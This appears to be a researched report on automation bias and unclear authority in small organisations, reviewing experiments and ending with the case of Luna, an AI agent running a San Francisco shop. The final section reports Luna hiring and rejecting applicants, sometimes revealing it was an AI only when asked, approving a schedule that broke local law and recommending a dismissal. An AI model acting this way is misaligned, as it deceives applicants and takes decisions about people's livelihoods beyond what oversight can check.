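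Researchers calculate both from two rates. If the task is to identify applicants who should get nothing, the hit rate H is the share of ineligible applicants whom the manager refuses, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of eligible applicants whom the manager also refuses. Then

sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher c means that the manager demands more evidence before refusing anyone.

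Suppose an office manager assesses 200 invented applications, half of them eligible, first alone and then with a chatbot. The chatbot's suggested refusals appear at the top of each file and make a refusal already feel partly justified.

| | Working alone | With suggested refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible applicants refused | 69 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Eligible applicants refused | 16 of 100 | 31 of 100 |
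| Wrong decisions in total | 47 | 47 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Criterion, c | +0.25 | −0.25 |

The manager is right 76.5% of the time in both columns and is equally good at telling the two groups apart, but almost twice as many people who deserved a grant are now refused one. A charity that tracked only overall accuracy would conclude that the chatbot had changed nothing. The totals match exactly because the example is symmetrical, and with other proportions they would differ slightly.

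In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for this kind of shift in an experiment with 290 people in the UK. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words that included misleading ones. Some worked alone. Others got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either on its own, with an explanation, or with a way to explore other interpretations. Another group used a "hypothesis-driven" design, which let them explore the evidence and its uncertainties but didn't recommend an answer.

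Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who got a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Their criterion was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone when the recommendation was bare, and 0.34 lower when it came with an explanation. The larger drop is surprising, because a supplier might well offer an explanation as a safeguard. The hypothesis-driven group's criterion stayed close to that of people working alone, but this group took much longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle against 28.9 with a bare recommendation.

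It is less clear whether the lower criterion was a fault. Benk and Miller treat people's unaided standard as the one to preserve, but their participants already leaned strongly towards answering "no" when they worked alone, so a nudge towards "yes" could have been an improvement. That depends on which mistake is worse. Wrongly spotting a theme in a word puzzle does no harm, while a charity that wrongly refuses a hardship grant may leave someone without heating.

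The same terms apply to the emissions experiment. Having to type in the right figure seems to have raised participants' criterion for calling the AI wrong and left their sensitivity about the same, although Beck and colleagues did not analyse their results this way.

### Biased shortlists

A recommendation can influence people more when no answer is clearly right, as often happens in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Each list had five men. Four were equally qualified, two of them white and the other two both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and was included partly to disguise the study's purpose. Participants had four minutes to pick three candidates, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations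 that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

Participants had to pick three candidates, so anyone who avoided the unqualified man ended up with a majority from one group. The results for the better-paid jobs follow.

| AI recommendations | Chance that most of those picked were white |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Moderately favouring white candidates | 75% |
| Favouring only white candidates | 90% |
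| Moderately favouring the other group | 25% |
| Favouring only the other group | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices matched its rate almost exactly. Even those who rated the recommendations poor changed their choices after seeing them. Previous hiring experience made no significant difference.

In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson says, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." But bias is hard to see in one shortlist. Each participant saw only one severely biased list, and two recommended candidates of the same race could be a coincidence. A company filling hundreds of posts could find the pattern in its records, but a charity that hires twice a year could follow a biased tool for a decade without enough cases to notice.

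The experiment by Wilson and colleagues mainly measured how much the AI influenced people's choices, rather than how often it led them to make bad ones. The four real candidates were equally good, so participants needed some way to choose between them and could follow the AI without picking a worse candidate. The AI never recommended the unqualified man, so the results do not show how many people would have shortlisted him on its advice. The distinction matters less to the candidates, since an equally qualified person still lost an interview because of a biased recommendation.

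### Advice no better than a coin toss

People might follow a tool less if they knew it might be biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 members of the US public to grant or deny parole to people described in profiles adapted from real criminal records. Each participant decided eight cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The order varied. The recommendations were simulated and were right exactly half the time, which is no better than chance.

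Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who ignored the recommendations would have agreed with them about half the time. Agreement of 58.9% would be expected from someone who followed the AI blindly in roughly 18% of cases and decided independently in the rest. Yet accuracy hardly changed. It was 60.2% alone, 59.4% with the AI and 59.8% with both the AI and the chart. When people are right only 60% of the time, replacing some of their judgements with recommendations no better than coin tosses reduces accuracy too little to detect among 48 participants.

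Daish and colleagues put more weight on another result. The gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates shrank from 26.6 percentage points when participants worked alone to 11.1 with the chart, and the gap between men and women shrank in a similar way. Most or all of this may be because participants judged fewer cases alone than with the chart. If an unbiased person had a 60% chance of getting each case right, luck alone would produce an average gap of about 27 points over eight cases, four from each racial group, and about 14 over 32 cases. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter, but this calculation gives reason to doubt that. The study provides weak evidence that a warning about bias makes decisions fairer, and no clear evidence that it makes people follow the tool less.

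### What makes it worse, and where the results conflict

Effort is the best-supported cause, because Beck and colleagues varied it at random. A hardship form with "refuse" already ticked would probably have the same effect. Answers that are hard to check seem to work similarly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that adding explanations does not reliably help.

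Trust in AI is another likely cause, although researchers can't randomly assign people's attitudes to test this. Beck and colleagues surveyed some of their participants a week before the task. Those who liked AI more missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall despite wrongly rejecting more correct figures. But the task favoured sceptics, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong. With a chatbot that gets 90 in 100 answers right, the same suspicion could easily do more harm than good.

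The evidence on workload is mixed. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists relied more on the AI under time pressure. They did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one more often, but when they did, their answers were further off. Rosbach and colleagues also cite one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it. A hurried person may accept the AI's answer, or ignore it and go with their first impression.

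Researchers also disagree about how much early experience with an AI system affects people's later behaviour. Bengio and colleagues say it has a strong effect, and the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the first three AI figures all correct for half their participants and all wrong for the rest. It made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. Three examples may be too few to form a habit, and a year of good summaries might have an effect that a ten-table task cannot show.

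Experience protected the radiologists and pathologists to some extent, but hiring experience did not protect Wilson's participants. This may be because expertise helps most when there is a mistake to find, and there was none to find among Wilson's equally qualified candidates. Inexperienced people also have more to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors and made no difference to specialists, but biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

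People also reject advice they should take. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans overall. One measure of how much people follow advice is the weight of advice, which is the distance they move towards the advice divided by the gap between it and their first answer. If the office manager would have paid £200, the chatbot suggests £100 and the manager settles on £150, the weight is 0.5. According to Rosbach and colleagues, that is generally a sensible weight for well-meant, independent advice, but people on average move only about 30% of the way. In a study of family doctors estimating cancer risk with an AI, the average weight was about 0.54.

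A manager who changes their mind after reading a chatbot's suggestion has not necessarily shown automation bias. Moving halfway towards the suggestion, a weight of 0.5, is reasonable if it draws on information the manager doesn't have, but too far if it is based on an error about what the file says.

### What online participants can show about a manager

Most of these experiments used people recruited online who would never meet anyone affected by their answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that much of the automation bias found in such studies may come from participants who have no incentive to check. Five of the studies it covers found the bias in workers from Amazon's online labour market, who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. Three others gave experts a realistic version of their own work and found much weaker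 evidence of it, and four more with experts on suitable tasks found none.

A lack of motivation cannot fully explain why people accept bad recommendations. Some online participants do pay little attention. In 345 of the 2,300 trials that Wilson and colleagues ran, or 15%, someone shortlisted the man whose CV was for a different job, and the researchers discarded those trials. But when Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus for accuracy, it did not help, though it was only 75p and only the most accurate tenth could win it. Wrong suggestions also misled the radiologists, who were doing a version of their own job, although no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

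Unlike all these participants, a manager at a small charity knows some of the people concerned. That should improve sensitivity, because a mistake about a familiar client is easy to spot, as a mistyped number was for most of the emissions participants. It is less certain to keep the manager's criterion from falling. In Benk and Miller's experiment, participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but a recommendation lowered their criterion just as much. The participants were laypeople solving word puzzles, so the study doesn't justify Benk and Miller's conclusion that experts are as susceptible as novices. Still, the manager could be very good at catching false statements about familiar clients and yet accept weaker grounds for refusing everyone else.

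The experiments may also understate the problem because their tools were wrong often, in 30% of the word puzzles and mammograms that counted and in half the parole cases. The charity's chatbot might be wrong once a fortnight. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on an algorithm after it has performed well, but none of these experiments tested how people respond to a first bad answer after months of good ones.

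The charity's situation is most like that of Wilson's participants when it is hiring. Much like them, the director choosing an adviser from 120 applications has a few minutes for each and a recommendation already on the screen. The director has far more reason than they did to care who gets the job, but knows the applicants no better.

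## Why does unclear authority lead staff to overstep?

The people in these experiments all knew that the decision was theirs. In a small office, who should decide is often unclear, and staff can overstep by making a decision that belongs to someone else or letting a tool make it. People did this long before AI, but a chatbot now gives them a well-argued answer in seconds to questions that once had to wait for the director because nobody else could answer them.

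### Three ways to overstep

Suppose someone applies for the charity's adviser post an hour after the deadline and explains that their child was in hospital. The receptionist, who looks after the recruitment software, asks the chatbot what to do. It replies that it is fairest to treat every candidate alike and drafts a kind refusal, which the receptionist sends. The receptionist has used AI advice to take a decision that belongs to the director, who might well have made an exception.

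The bookkeeper oversteps by letting the tool decide who gets a grant. While the office manager is on holiday, the director asks the bookkeeper to "get the hardship grants out". The bookkeeper pastes twelve applications into the chatbot, gets back seven names and pays those tenants. Nobody has thought about any of the twelve tenants, whereas the receptionist did at least think about the late applicant.

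An adviser asks the chatbot whether the charity represents tenants who owe more than £2,000 in rent. The charity has no rule on this, because the casework manager judges each case separately. The chatbot answers that advice charities tend to give priority to tenants with manageable arrears. The adviser tells the tenant "we don't take cases over £2,000", and a colleague starts saying it too. The adviser has treated the chatbot's output as the charity's policy, although nobody there adopted it. This is probably the hardest kind of overstepping to discover, because tenants who hear the rule go away and the casework manager never sees a file.

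None of these people broke a rule they knew about. Telling them not to exceed their authority would have changed little, because each of them thought they were doing their job.

### How staff come to take other people's decisions

Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that everyone knows who has formal authority. Rogers and Blenko's *Who Has the D?* (2006), where "D" stands for "decision", describes companies where people did not know. They asked product developers and marketers at one carmaker who had the right to decide two features of new models. Noise Between Stations' *A Recipe for a Decision-Making Bottleneck* reproduces the answers.

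| Decision | Product developers who said "we do" | Marketers who said "we do" |
|---|---|---|
| Which features are standard | 64% | 83% |
| Which colours to offer | 77% | 61% |

If one department did hold the right, most people in the other were wrong about it. The result at the carmaker was delay, presumably because each department could hold up the other. At the charity, nobody can hold up the receptionist's email. When nobody has said who decides, anyone who has an answer can act on it, and with a chatbot on every desk, any member of staff could have one.

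Staff who are unsure what the director would allow can't reliably guess it from the quality of the tool. Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* summarises a study of company founders, which is closer to small organisations than most of this research. Founders who thought AI was as good as people at about half of customer-service inquiries still differed sharply over whether to leave the work to AI alone. The researchers then gave founders either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI. Compared with the pessimistic version, the optimistic one raised founders' belief in AI's performance by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to delegate by about 4, but large differences between founders remained. The study covers what founders would delegate themselves, so it doesn't measure overstepping by staff. But it suggests that two directors with the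 same opinion of the same chatbot could want quite different things from a receptionist.

Staff also overstep when they assume that being given a task includes making the decision behind it. Bain & Company, Rogers and Blenko's consulting firm, separates five roles: recommending, agreeing, giving input, deciding and performing. The director meant the bookkeeper only to perform, but the bookkeeper also decided. This mistake is easy to make at the charity because the office manager normally does both, so nobody has ever had to distinguish them. AI makes it even easier because a single request to the chatbot produces a payment list. Choosing seven tenants from twelve used to take an afternoon of reading, and anyone doing it would have noticed that they were making choices.

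*From Tool to Agent* (2026) identifies three roles for AI at work: assistant, arbiter and manager. When AI is an assistant, workers keep final authority and accountability. The charity has never said which role its chatbot has, so the bookkeeper can treat it as an arbiter while the director assumes it is an assistant.

Fluent output may also make people feel competent outside their own job. The receptionist's refusal letter probably read as well as a personnel specialist's, and a polished letter is easy to mistake for a sound decision. The evidence for this is indirect. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes a study of clinical decision-support systems in which people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, while novices and experts judged it more accurately. If that holds in offices, the colleague who is "good with computers" may be more at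 risk than the one who avoids them. But few researchers have measured the gap between confidence and skill. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, of which only three tested performance and most of the rest relied on self-ratings.

Many employers encourage staff to use AI without setting limits. Most managers in the Resume Builder poll said their company encouraged them to use it in managing staff, yet 24% of those who used it had no training in using it ethically, according to the law firm Proskauer. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Where AI breaks or breaks through* reports that seven in ten of 1,000 senior executives described unclear decision rights and accountability, and governance that couldn't keep up. In another IBM study of 8,400 people, 64% had AI guidelines, and 65% said the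 guidelines were already behind how they worked. IBM sells AI services, and the executives it surveyed probably run organisations far larger than a charity. Still, staff in a small office are just as likely to be told to "use AI wherever you can", and that instruction covers the late job application as well as the newsletter.

### Can staff pass the blame to the tool?

A worker who expects the tool to be blamed for a mistake has less reason to check its output. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model in which workers delegate too much and check too little, even without automation bias. They do so because they have to put in the effort of checking, and their institution's standards may not reflect that effort.

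In a simplified version of the published model, a small shift in blame can be enough to stop someone checking. Suppose checking a hardship application takes the bookkeeper 15 minutes, the chatbot is wrong one time in ten, and each missed mistake takes the bookkeeper three hours of apologies and corrections. Skipping the check then adds 18 minutes of work on average, so checking saves time. If colleagues put a fifth of the blame on the chatbot, and the bookkeeper spends a fifth less time dealing with mistakes as a result, that average falls to 14.4 minutes. A purely self-interested bookkeeper would now stop checking altogether. The published model has similar tipping points, where a tiny difference in how well people can verify AI output leads to very different behaviour. This calculation leaves out the tenant's loss, which would also count if the bookkeeper cared about it, as is likely in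 a housing charity.

RAND reports that making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias, which fits this account. But many people don't know who is accountable. Startups Magazine reports that in a survey by Asana, which sells work-management software, 39% of workers said that nobody was responsible when an AI agent failed or that they didn't know who was. Another 20% blamed the user, 18% the IT team and 9% the agent's creator. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that managers in a Wharton study also found responsibility for AI failures unclear.

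Some people seem to prefer not to know the reasons for a tool's recommendations. Ben Rand's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants acted as lending officers reviewing real requests for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to find out why an AI had flagged one borrower as riskier than another. Someone who hasn't seen the reason can't easily object to it, and may find it easier to say afterwards that the system decided.

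MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* refers to growing evidence that AI reduces users' sense of responsibility for the consequences of decisions. But the opposite can also happen. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful lending mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and weren't told which member had caused it. The first member was a human, in some versions the participant, and the second was either an AI or another human. On a 0-to-100 scale, participants gave the first member 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the second was an AI. This held even when they judged themselves. In the last study, they gave themselves 55.6 points with an AI partner and 45.3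 with a human one.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People saw the AI as having less freedom to act, so they expected the human to step in. If the bookkeeper thinks the same way, using a chatbot could increase their sense of responsibility. But these mistakes were imagined, and accepting responsibility is easy when no job or reputation depends on it. The researchers also asked about blame only after the mistake, so their results don't show whether anyone would have checked more carefully beforehand.

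### An AI with a name and a job title

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), from Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group, reports the best-known experiment on this question. It tested whether people check AI work less carefully when their employer treats the AI as a colleague. The researchers surveyed 1,261 personnel and finance managers. About a week later, 857 of them took part in the experiment, and the researchers kept the 813 who passed an attention check.

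Each manager had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. Personnel managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. Everyone in the same field saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied the supposed source. One group read that they had drafted the documents using an AI tool. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to them and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The third group read that a human employee called Alex had written the drafts.

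Calling the AI an employee had no statistically significant average effect on any of the main outcomes. Differences appeared only among managers whose own employers already listed AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts, which 23% of those surveyed reported. The table shows the estimated effect of changing the label from "AI tool" to "AI employee".

| Outcome | All managers | Managers whose employers list AI on charts |
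|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.44 → 0.37 |
| Asked for another reviewer when doing so could cost them money | 46% → 49% | 50% → 72% |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 59% → 57% | 51% → 42% |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 14% → 17% | 19% → 27% |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of their flags that were right. It fell from 0.44 to 0.37, which is the 16% drop that Wiles and colleagues report. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives 18% fewer errors found and does not mention that the effect was limited to one group. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also presents the effects as general. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, correctly limits them to that group.

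If 23% of the 813 managers worked for such employers, the striking numbers are based on only about 60 managers for each label. The evidence that responsibility shifted more in these firms than in others is also weak by the usual statistical standard. The researchers could randomly assign labels but not employers, so the experiment does not show that putting AI on a chart makes managers careless. Managers at these firms may have differed in other ways, although the researchers found that company size, industry and the managers' own AI use did not explain the pattern.

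The descriptions also differed in more than the label. In the tool version, the managers had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. In the other version, ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and had done the drafting. Managers may therefore have checked less because they hadn't drafted the documents themselves, regardless of what the AI was called. Wiles gives a similar explanation in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, where she describes the managers' attitude as "it's already not my job".

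Matthew Kropp, one of the paper's authors, told Rogelberg that asking for another review amounted to "passing the buck", but the study allows a kinder reading. The researchers paid managers for asking if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and penalised them for asking if they had caught most. Among managers whose employers list AI on charts, the "AI employee" label made requests for review match performance better. These managers did worse, but they were also more likely to ask for help when they needed it. A receptionist would likewise be right to ask the director to look at the late application.

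The experiment therefore supports only part of the case that unclear authority leads to overstepping. It gives some evidence that people check less when responsibility seems to lie elsewhere, which is how the bookkeeper ended up paying seven unchecked grants. No participant had the chance to make a decision that belonged to a colleague or to invent a policy. Even the managers most affected by the label assigned more responsibility to themselves than to the AI.

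Only 9% of the managers surveyed worked in organisations with up to 50 staff, and AI agents appeared on organisation charts more often in large firms. A charity of fourteen people may have no chart, but it could easily give its chatbot a name. Krass reports that one manager's organisation calls its AI agent Kevin and asks, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" If the charity's staff start talking this way, they may stop asking who chose to rely on the chatbot.

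### Responsibility without authority

People can know exactly who makes a decision and still misrepresent it. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes field research in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. At a large German bank the researchers followed from 2019 to 2025, an AI system approved or rejected loans automatically. Loan officers could not override it but had to explain and justify its decisions to customers.

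For each rejection, the system gave the officers a few bullet points that often made little sense to them. A rejection might list an "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans. The officers worried that admitting their confusion would damage their standing as experts, so they hid the AI's role and gave familiar banking reasons instead, such as a weak credit history or stricter income thresholds because of inflation. These weren't necessarily the reasons the system had used. Customers often left confused, several noticed that the officers were unsure, and some moved to another bank.

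The result resembles the adviser's £2,000 rule, since customers heard about a standard that had not decided their case. But the loan officers knew that the system had the authority to decide and they did not. Their difficulty was closer to what researchers call role conflict, where the demands of a job are incompatible. They had to defend decisions as experts without being able to make or understand them. QIC-WD's *Role Stress* distinguishes role conflict from role ambiguity, where people are unsure of their responsibilities, how they should behave or what counts as success.

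The officers could also have blamed the computer for rejections, but they hid its role from customers. Harvard Business Review reports that people's responses depended largely on whom they answered to and whom they had to convince. At a global consumer goods company, internal recruiters enthusiastically adopted an AI tool that predicted candidates' suitability from data on past employees. These cases show how people behave under different pressures, but not how often they behave that way. The charity could end up in the same position as the bank if its recruitment software rejected someone and the director then had to explain why over the phone.

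Staff may also hide their use of AI from their managers. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, reports experiments in which supervisors trusted an employee's report 68% of the time if the employee had not used AI and 24% of the time if the employee had. An adviser who expects that reaction has good reason not to mention where the £2,000 rule came from, and the casework manager then has no reason to question it.

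### Overstepping or holding back

Kahn and colleagues studied role ambiguity as a source of stress at work in the 1960s. Rizzo, House and Lirtzman (1970) then developed separate measures of role conflict and role ambiguity and gave them to managers. Managers who reported more conflict or ambiguity tended to be less satisfied, more anxious and more inclined to leave. These are signs of strain, which could lead an employee to avoid a decision just as easily as to overstep. Later questionnaires don't always cover authority. The six statements on ambiguity in Wright State University's *Role Stressor Scales* cover duties and expectations, such as "My job duties are clearly defined", but not who may take which decision. The receptionist could therefore score as perfectly clear about the job and still refuse the late applicant.

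Surveys about AI policies show less than their headlines suggest, although they seem more relevant. In January 2025, Resume Now, a company that sells résumé tools, surveyed 1,023 US workers. Half said their organisation's AI policies were clear, and 57% admitted using AI in ways that might violate them, according to PropertyCasualty360. These totals don't show that unclear policies cause violations. If both percentages refer to everyone in the survey, the possible violators could include everyone with unclear policies or everyone with clear ones. Someone who finds a policy unclear will also be less sure whether they have broken it.

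A smaller survey by Red Eagle Tech, a technology company, found that 54.5% of 200 full-time office and administrative workers had no clear or enabling AI policy. Nearly a third used unapproved tools, whether or not their employer had formal restrictions. In Workplace Journal's *AI policy gaps in the workplace could undermine productivity, study finds*, Red Eagle Tech's director says that without a policy, risk-takers use AI secretly while careful staff miss out on its benefits. DORA, a research programme on software development, similarly says that programmers may become too cautious or too permissive when the rules are vague. Both accounts are plausible, but neither includes evidence on who reacts in which way.

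The largest study suggests that staff hold back when direction is unclear. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) used surveys of more than 30,000 US employees from 2023 to early 2026. People who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI at least several times a week, after allowing for differences such as demographics. Without a clear strategy, frequent use was associated with more burnout. The same pattern appeared among people who changed jobs, which makes it less likely that stable personality differences explain it. But the direction of cause remains uncertain, because frequent users may pay more attention to what their employer says about AI.

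These surveys mostly measure the use of AI tools, which is different from taking decisions. A worker who avoids AI because the rules are vague may still refuse a late applicant without asking anyone, while another may use it all day and bring every consequential decision to the director. A clear strategy could increase overstepping if its only message is to use AI more. Makridis also found that employees seem to infer the strategy more from everyday management, especially feedback, than from formal policy. In an office of fourteen, the director might set the policy by praising a quick reply without asking who decided its content.

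Unclear authority probably leads to either response, depending on the circumstances. The conditions below follow from the mechanisms above, but nobody has tested them together.

| Condition | Overstepping more likely | Holding back more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | A client in the room needs an answer | Nobody will notice a delay |
| Blame for a mistake | Falls on the tool, or on nobody | Falls on whoever acted |
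| Message about AI | Encouragement without limits | Silence or warnings |
| The tool's answer | Arrives quickly and sounds certain | Comes with obvious doubts |

Small organisations probably meet the first condition for overstepping more often than large ones, because the person who answers the phone also hears how urgent the case is. But if the director sits ten feet away, asking takes less time than typing the question into a chatbot, provided the receptionist realises there is something to ask.

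### A study that could decide it

A useful study would randomly give some small organisations a short list of who takes which decisions, while others made no change. With the organisations' consent, researchers would then send them invented cases, such as a late job application or a grant request that doesn't fit the criteria. They would record whether each recipient decided the case, referred it to the right colleague or left it alone. This would distinguish overstepping from holding back, which a survey about AI use cannot do. Asking staff how well they handle authority would not replace this study. Peh and colleagues cite a review that found no validated test of individuals' full range of skills in controlling AI agents, including setting an agent's scope and permissions.

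About 76 organisations, with ten cases in each, would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if staff wrongly decided 20% of the cases themselves when authority was unclear and 10% when they had the list. This estimate allows for some similarity between cases in the same office.

Testing whether AI makes unclear authority worse would require a larger study. Half of the organisations in each group would have to handle the cases without a chatbot, to show whether the list of deciders prevented more overstepping where staff had a chatbot. Without this comparison, a study could show that naming deciders helps, but not whether the chatbot contributed to the problem. Detecting an extra effect of ten percentage points would take roughly four times as many organisations, or about 300.

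## What happened when an AI managed a small shop?

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a small research company in San Francisco, opened a shop there called Andon Market and put an AI agent named Luna in charge of the shop and its staff. Luna runs on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That summer Andon Labs dismissed one of the shop's workers on Luna's recommendation and announced that, as far as it knew, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human.

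Unlike most of the employers in the surveys, Andon Labs is a small organisation. *Andon Labs*, a profile by Y Combinator, one of its investors, lists a team of ten. But few small employers share its purpose of building "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Co-founder Axel Backlund told Leib (2026), in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, that the founders want to see how AI models behave in situations they expect to become common. The company therefore had reasons to leave Luna alone that an ordinary shopkeeper would not have.

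### The shop and its manager

According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an AI called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, hired the staff and watched the shop through security cameras. In *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post from the shop's thirteenth day, Luna wrote that it controlled hiring and scheduling, among other things. It said that most daily decisions happened without human input and that it consulted "the Board" when it ran into obstacles. It also said it could "technically" fire employees but would not do so lightly.

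Andon Labs was the legal employer of all the staff and guaranteed their pay. In its launch post, quoted in Fortune (2026), the company wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and added, "For now."

That promise did not help people who never got a job. Luna advertised the posts, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. A human shopkeeper might well have done the same, but Luna sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked. The Next Web describes a human review of the later dismissal but doesn't mention one for these rejections, so Luna may have made them alone.

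Luna also set rules and pay for the people it hired. Success, a business magazine, reports that Luna updated the employee handbook after seeing on camera that an employee was checking a phone during a slow hour. Luna set the women's pay $2 an hour below the man's. With so few employees, the pay figures alone cannot show whether sex or something else, such as experience, explains the gap.

When employees asked for something, Luna usually agreed. Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), a Chinese account of the experiment, reports that Luna and Mona, a second agent that runs a café for Andon Labs in Stockholm, approved all 26 requests for time off. One of Luna's employees asked for the next day off to attend a friend's graduation. Nobody could cover the shift, and even the employee thought it would be better to drop the request, but Luna insisted on the day off and the shop closed. Another employee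 wanted to work every day in May to save for a car. Luna agreed, although local law did not allow working seven days in a row, and withdrew its approval only after people at Andon Labs intervened.

The staff seem to have had little authority. When two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something in June, Luna was offline. The employee in the shop could not take cash, card or online payments because nobody had authorised them to. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and their mugs arrived broken.

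### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna wrote the attendance policy six days before it hired the worker whom Andon Labs later dismissed, according to TechFeed's Japanese summary of a report by The Decoder. Under the policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory. An agent like Luna works from the text its software gives it, so a policy it never looks up does not affect what it does.

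The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and on one day when the worker was alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna, the AI manager, logged only six of the late arrivals. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days were enough for a warning, so even those six may have justified one. But The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Luna tended to answer news of lateness with "no worries", and a worker who got that reply could reasonably believe the lateness had been excused.

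*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems besides lateness. Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then forbade it, but the worker went anyway. On another occasion, Luna wrote "STOP" when the worker was about to leave the shop unattended.

After weeks of this, Andon Labs asked Luna to make "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit".

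Luna found the handbook and recommended a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. After an Andon Labs staff member told Luna that the worker had already had warnings, it recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised giving the worker the news in a conversation, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), so a human had to deliver it.

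It is unclear what warnings the worker had received. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training over several months. Huxiu reports that Luna's staff were late 27 times and that Luna never sent a formal warning. Both could be right if Luna's warnings were informal, or if someone at Andon Labs had given the formal ones. Luna's policy called for a formal written warning before dismissal, so if the worker had received only friendly reminders, Luna's first recommendation was the one that followed the policy.

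### Who fired the worker?

| Part of the dismissal | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Wrote the attendance policy | Luna |
| Raised the lateness as a reason to act | Andon Labs |
| Found the policy and checked the record | Luna, when asked |
| Reported that the worker had already had warnings | Andon Labs |
| Recommended dismissal | Luna |
| Reviewed the recommendation and ended the employment | Andon Labs |

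Andon Labs calls this an AI firing, but concedes in its blog post of 14 August that "we had to remind her to act". *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, describes it the same way. Luna did write the rule and make the recommendation. Its first answer also supports this reading, because an agent that simply told its makers what they seemed to want would probably have proposed dismissal as soon as they asked about "the right fit". Andon Labs later replayed the scenario with other AI models and concluded that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict. That makes Luna's answer look less like a fluke, but a model that recommends dismissal when someone raises the subject might never do so unprompted.

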